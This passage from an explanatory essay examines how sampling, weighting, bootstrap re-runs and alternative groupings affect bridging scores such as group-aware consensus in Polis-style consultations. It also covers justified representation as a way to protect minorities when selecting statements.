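Ten participants from the district are a fair share for an opinion poll, but very few for a bridging score, which gives each group equal influence. Suppose the organisers score the district and the rest of the town as two groups, and 80 percent of each agree with a statement. The standard error of the group-aware consensus (GAC) is about 0.11 with 10 participants from the district and 90 from the rest of the town, but about 0.06 with 50 from each. So organisers who fix their groups in advance do better to draw equal numbers from each, and to give the district's votes less weight when they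 report overall support. If an algorithm infers the groups, drawing equal numbers also makes any disagreement between the district and the rest of the town more prominent on the map.

As in Austria, invited people still decide whether to take part. In the invented town, moderates make up 40 percent of group B, which sides with the taxi drivers. Sixty percent of these moderates agree that app companies should set their own fares, compared with 10 percent of B's firm opponents. If 6 percent of the moderates and 2 percent of the firm opponents accept an invitation, two-thirds of B's volunteers will be moderates, and B's measured agreement will be 43 percent instead of 30. If 95 percent of group A agrees, the GAC will be 0.41 instead of 0.285.

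Stratifying by demographics does little about this. Organisers could instead ask volunteers what they think about the apps and stratify by the answers, but they would need a reliable survey to set the share for each answer. A lottery also takes a lot of work, because organisers need a list of addresses or phone numbers and, at these acceptance rates, would have to invite about 28 members of B for each one who volunteered.

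### Weighting the votes

Weighting corrects a skewed sample after people have voted. A participant's weight is their category's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose everyone under 50 in the town belongs to group A, everyone else belongs to group B, and the groups are the same size, but 900 of the 1,000 participants are under 50. Each younger participant then has a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each older one has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5.

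The weights can be applied when the software draws the map and forms the groups, where they change the averages and variances it uses. They can also be applied when it scores a statement, so that each group's agreement rate is the total weight of its agree votes divided by the total weight of all its votes. The table shows the effect of the weights on the fares statement. As before, half of each group supports bus subsidies, and a 90/10 sample makes buses the main axis. The algorithm returns two groups in every case.

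| Where the weights enter | What divides the groups | Agreement rates | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Buses | 0.885 and 0.885 | 0.78 |
| Only the agreement rates | Buses | 0.625 and 0.625 | 0.39 |
| The map and the agreement rates | Apps | 0.95 and 0.30 | 0.285 |

Weighting only the rates, which is apparently what Demos did in Britain, halves the score but keeps the groups that the skewed sample produced. Weighting the map as well gives the same result as a sample with 500 people from each side. (In this example, weighting the map alone would have been enough, because everyone in each of the resulting groups has the same weight. In groups of mixed ages, the rates need weights too.)

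Weighting makes the results less precise. Each older participant now counts nine times as much as a younger one, so a few unusual older people can change the outcome. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which comes to 360 here. An overall figure from these 1,000 people is therefore about as precise as one from 360 people who needed no weights.

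The problem is worse for statements with few votes. Suppose 30 people vote on a late statement and only one of them is over 50. If the convener recalculates the weights so that this statement's voters match the town, that one person supplies half the total weight.

Weighting can't make up for people who didn't take part. If nobody over 50 takes part, the formula divides by zero. If only B's moderates take part, weighting gives them the whole group's influence, and the GAC is still twice the correct figure. Weights also apply only to votes, so they can't supply the statements that absent residents would have written.

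### Re-running the grouping

Anyone with the exported votes can test whether a result survives a different grouping. Gelauff's own recalculation often changed the number of groups, and Gelauff recommends that conveners run this test after voting closes, when they can also clean the data. Conveners should treat rejected statements and people with few votes as Polis does, and check how votes are coded, because the Polis database stores an agreement as −1 and the export file stores it as +1.

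A convener can also delete the votes that Polis automatically records for authors before forming the groups. Polis counts people as agreeing with any statement they submit, without asking them. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict their positions on their own statements, and predicted disagreement in 18.5 percent of the cases he could assess. Somebody might, for example, submit a view they oppose to see how others vote on it.

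The test has two parts. First, the convener divides the participants into two, three, four and five groups, starting the algorithm from several positions, and scores every statement each time. Second, the convener draws a new sample of the same size from the existing participants with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all, and scores the statements again. Repeating this several hundred times, a method called the bootstrap, shows how much the scores would vary if different but similar people had taken part. The groups do not need to match between runs, because the convener compares only the statements' scores.

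However, the scores must be comparable, and the GAC tends to fall as the number of groups rises. One solution is to take the square root of the GAC with two groups, the cube root with three, and so on. This gives the agreement rate that would produce the same GAC if every group had it. Another is to use max-min agreement, the rate in the group that agrees least, as in the table below. The town now has equal numbers in A and B, and three statements are up for selection. Ninety percent of every group support compulsory insurance. Ninety-five percent of people on one side of the bus dispute support higher bus subsidies, as do 60 percent on the other.

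| Statement | Two groups, divided over apps | Two groups, divided over buses | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Higher bus subsidies | 0.775 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| App companies set their own fares | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the bus statement passes if the groups divide over apps and fails under the other two groupings. Only the insurance statement passes under all three.

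A convener should require a statement to pass in a set share of the resampled runs, such as 95 percent. If it had to pass in every run, its chance of qualifying would fall as the number of runs grew. A statement with a 99 percent chance of passing each run has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 runs in a row, and less than a 1 percent chance of passing 500.

Even the 95 percent rule raises the standard, especially for statements with few votes. Suppose the threshold is a GAC of 0.723, as in Collective Constitutional AI, and the two groups are fixed and equally supportive. A statement with 70 votes from each group would need a measured GAC of about 0.80 to pass in 95 percent of runs, and one with 30 votes from each would need about 0.83. Late statements usually have fewer votes, so the rule disadvantages people who arrive late. Closing submissions some days before voting ends would reduce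 this disadvantage.

A stable result can still be wrong. If the taxi supporters stayed away, every resample would consist of app supporters, and the fares statement would pass nearly every time. An error can also persist across runs if it comes from something the convener leaves unchanged, such as a two-dimensional map that hides a third dispute.

### Scoring the same votes under several kinds of group

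Re-running the algorithm compares one inferred grouping with another, but readers may care about a divide between parties or age groups instead. A convener who has surveyed the participants can score the same votes under both kinds of grouping. In an earlier example, one statement's lowest agreement rate was 0.75 across opinion clusters and 0.50 across parties, while another's was 0.72 in both cases. If the convener ranks statements by their lowest rate under either grouping, the second ranks higher, with 0.72 against 0.50.

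Agreement under two separate groupings does not guarantee agreement in every combination of them. Suppose each combination of party and cluster has 250 people, who agree with a statement at these rates:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Whole party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party L | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Party R | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Whole cluster | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The agreement rate is 0.75 in each party and each cluster, but only half of the L members in cluster 2 and half of the R members in cluster 1 agree. A convener can also check each combination of groups, but the combinations soon become small as more groupings are added. Four parties, five clusters and three age bands make 60 combinations, so 1,000 participants would give an average of fewer than 17 people in each.

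Because small groups often have low scores by chance, the convener could count a group as objecting only when its agreement rate is below the threshold by more than the margin of error. If 60 percent of a group of 25 agree, that margin is about 19 points. This rule would prevent many false alarms but also make the objections of a small minority easier to miss.

Taking the lowest rate gives every group under every definition a veto, so each added definition can only remove statements from the list. Reporting the scores separately avoids this and tells readers more. If a proposal unites the clusters but divides the parties, a politician may want to know both facts. However, it also lets people with an interest in the proposal quote only the favourable score. Publishing the list of groupings before voting begins would at least prevent the convener from choosing one to suit the result. Some choice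 remains, because the convener still decides which traits to ask about, and participants may not want to reveal them. (A second axis in Community Notes would be a similar remedy, since X could then check agreement across two divides.)

### Selecting statements without fixing groups

Justified representation safeguards minorities without naming any groups. Aziz, Brill and colleagues defined it in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) for elections in which voters approve of as many candidates as they like. In a consultation with n participants and k selected statements, it requires that whenever at least n/k people approve of the same statement, at least one of them approves of a selected statement.

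To check a list, the convener sets aside everyone who approves of at least one statement on it. The list fails if n/k or more of the remaining people approve of the same statement.

In this example, residents 1 to 5 are in group A, residents 6 to 10 are in group B, and the convener will select three statements.

| Statement | Residents who approve | Approval in A | Approval in B | Max-min agreement |
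|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers must have liability insurance | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cars must pass an annual inspection | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Drivers must pass a background check | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Drivers must accept cash | 4, 5, 9, 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Bridging selects the first three statements. Residents 4, 5, 9 and 10 approve of none of them, although all four approve of the cash statement. With ten residents and three selected statements, a group that approves of the same statement must be represented if it has at least 10/3 members, or about 3.3. These four residents are enough, so the list fails. Replacing the background-check statement with the cash statement gives everyone something they approve of and lowers the total max-min score from 1.8 to 1.6. The test applies to any four people who approve of the same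 statement, so the convener did not have to know that these four formed a group.

Bridging can leave out many more people than this. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups of six people. Each group has a statement that is popular among its own members and has no support in the other group. The same two people, one from each group, support three other statements. These three have the highest max-min scores, at one-sixth, so a bridging method that selects three statements chooses them and leaves ten of the twelve people with nothing they approve of. The paper compares this to a forum for Celtics and Knicks fans where the only posts both sides like are about a player who has played for both teams.

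Aziz and colleagues proved that a selection with justified representation always exists, but that several well-known voting rules can fail to find one. Revel and colleagues use a procedure that always finds one. It selects the statement with the most approvals, sets aside the people who approve of it, and repeats this with the remaining people until no statement has at least n/k approvals among them. Each round sets aside at least n/k people, so k rounds are always enough. Any remaining places go to the statements with the highest bridging scores. In the ten-person example, the procedure selects one of the three tied statements, then the cash statement, and then another of the tied statements.

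Revel and colleagues tested this on Remesh discussions of campus protests, with about 300 participants in each of two sessions. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments by max-min agreement across left, centre and right. On five questions, the selection lacked justified representation. On average, 15 percent of participants approved of none of the selected comments. Requiring justified representation reduced this to 4 percent. The total bridging score without the requirement was on average only 1.06 times the score with it.

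The requirement lowered the bridging score only slightly because the procedure never needed more than two comments to satisfy it, leaving at least six places for bridging. But Revel and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a list of k statements can keep only 1/k of the bridging score it would otherwise have had. If the participants fall into a few groups, and each group has at least one statement that all its members approve of, the convener can reserve one place per group and fill the rest by score. With three groups and eight places, the bridging score would then be at least five-eighths of its maximum. A weakness of the test is that Remesh had predicted most of the votes, and the researchers counted a predicted chance of agreement above one half as approval.

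A convener cannot tell whether someone approves of a statement they never saw. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) distinguishes selections that could provide justified representation, depending on the missing votes, from those that must provide it whatever those votes are. In at least one model of missing votes, a computer can check both conditions efficiently. In a typical Polis conversation, where most votes are missing, many selections would probably meet only the weaker condition.

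Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, instead change which statements participants see. They prove that choosing these statements before voting starts can require a number of participants that grows with at least the eleventh power of the number of statements, which is impractical. Their method uses earlier votes to choose what newcomers see, and concentrates on statements that might represent people whom the current selection leaves out. A convener would need to control the order in which the platform shows statements. The method's guarantee also weakens for statements that arrive too late to collect enough votes, so they suggest a deadline for submissions.

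They also use a stronger criterion, extended justified representation, which guarantees larger groups more statements. Suppose 49 percent of participants agree on ten statements and the other 51 percent agree on a different ten. The ten statements with the most approvals all come from the larger side. Ordinary justified representation would require only one statement from the smaller side, while the extended version requires four, because 49 percent of participants is enough to claim four tenths of the list but not five tenths.

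Halpern and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on 13 Polis datasets, using predictions to fill in missing votes. Each simulated participant voted on only 20 statements. In 83 percent of cases, the method reached a score high enough to guarantee that the extended criterion was met. Choosing the statements with the most approvals, even with every vote available, fell short of that score in 38 percent of cases, although some of those selections may still have met the criterion.

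Before the test, they removed statements that more than 60 percent of participants approved of, because these made the criteria too easy to satisfy. If a convener selects ten statements and more than 90 percent of participants approve of one of them, that statement satisfies ordinary justified representation by itself, because fewer than a tenth of the participants don't approve of it. The criterion therefore gives participants little protection in a conversation with several very popular statements.

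The criterion also does not test for common ground. If the five members of B in the ten-person example approved only of banning the apps, the convener would have to select the ban, even if everyone in A opposed it.

### Why these criteria still depend on the sample

Justified representation takes the participants as given, so taxi supporters who never voted cannot be part of any group it protects. Halpern and colleagues assume that each participant is an independent random draw from the population, which is not true of an open call. Revel and colleagues ask whether everyone on a platform should count, or only the users who saw a post, and conclude that the answer will probably vary between platforms.

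It is also more vulnerable to mobilisation than a bridging score with fixed groups. Suppose 300 of 1,000 participants support the taxi drivers, and the convener selects ten statements. The guarantee covers any 100 people who approve of the same statement, so the 300 are well above the minimum. If the app companies bring in 4,000 customers, the minimum rises to 500 and the 300 taxi supporters lose the guarantee. The GAC would not change as long as the groups stayed the same. Weighting participants to match the population could restore the balance, but only for traits the convener had measured.

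The best evidence on how people respond to such a method is the randomised trial mentioned earlier, in which participants felt better represented by a social-choice summary than by the Polis one. The social-choice method came from the same field as justified representation and aimed to cover all perspectives. Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, also tested a method from the study of argumentation, which aimed to avoid contradictions among the comments within each perspective.

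The trial kept recruitment constant. It also measured whether people felt represented, which is different from finding common ground. A summary could score well on that measure by including comments that one side values and the other rejects. Venkat says the method still needs theoretical work before it is fully suited to real consultations.
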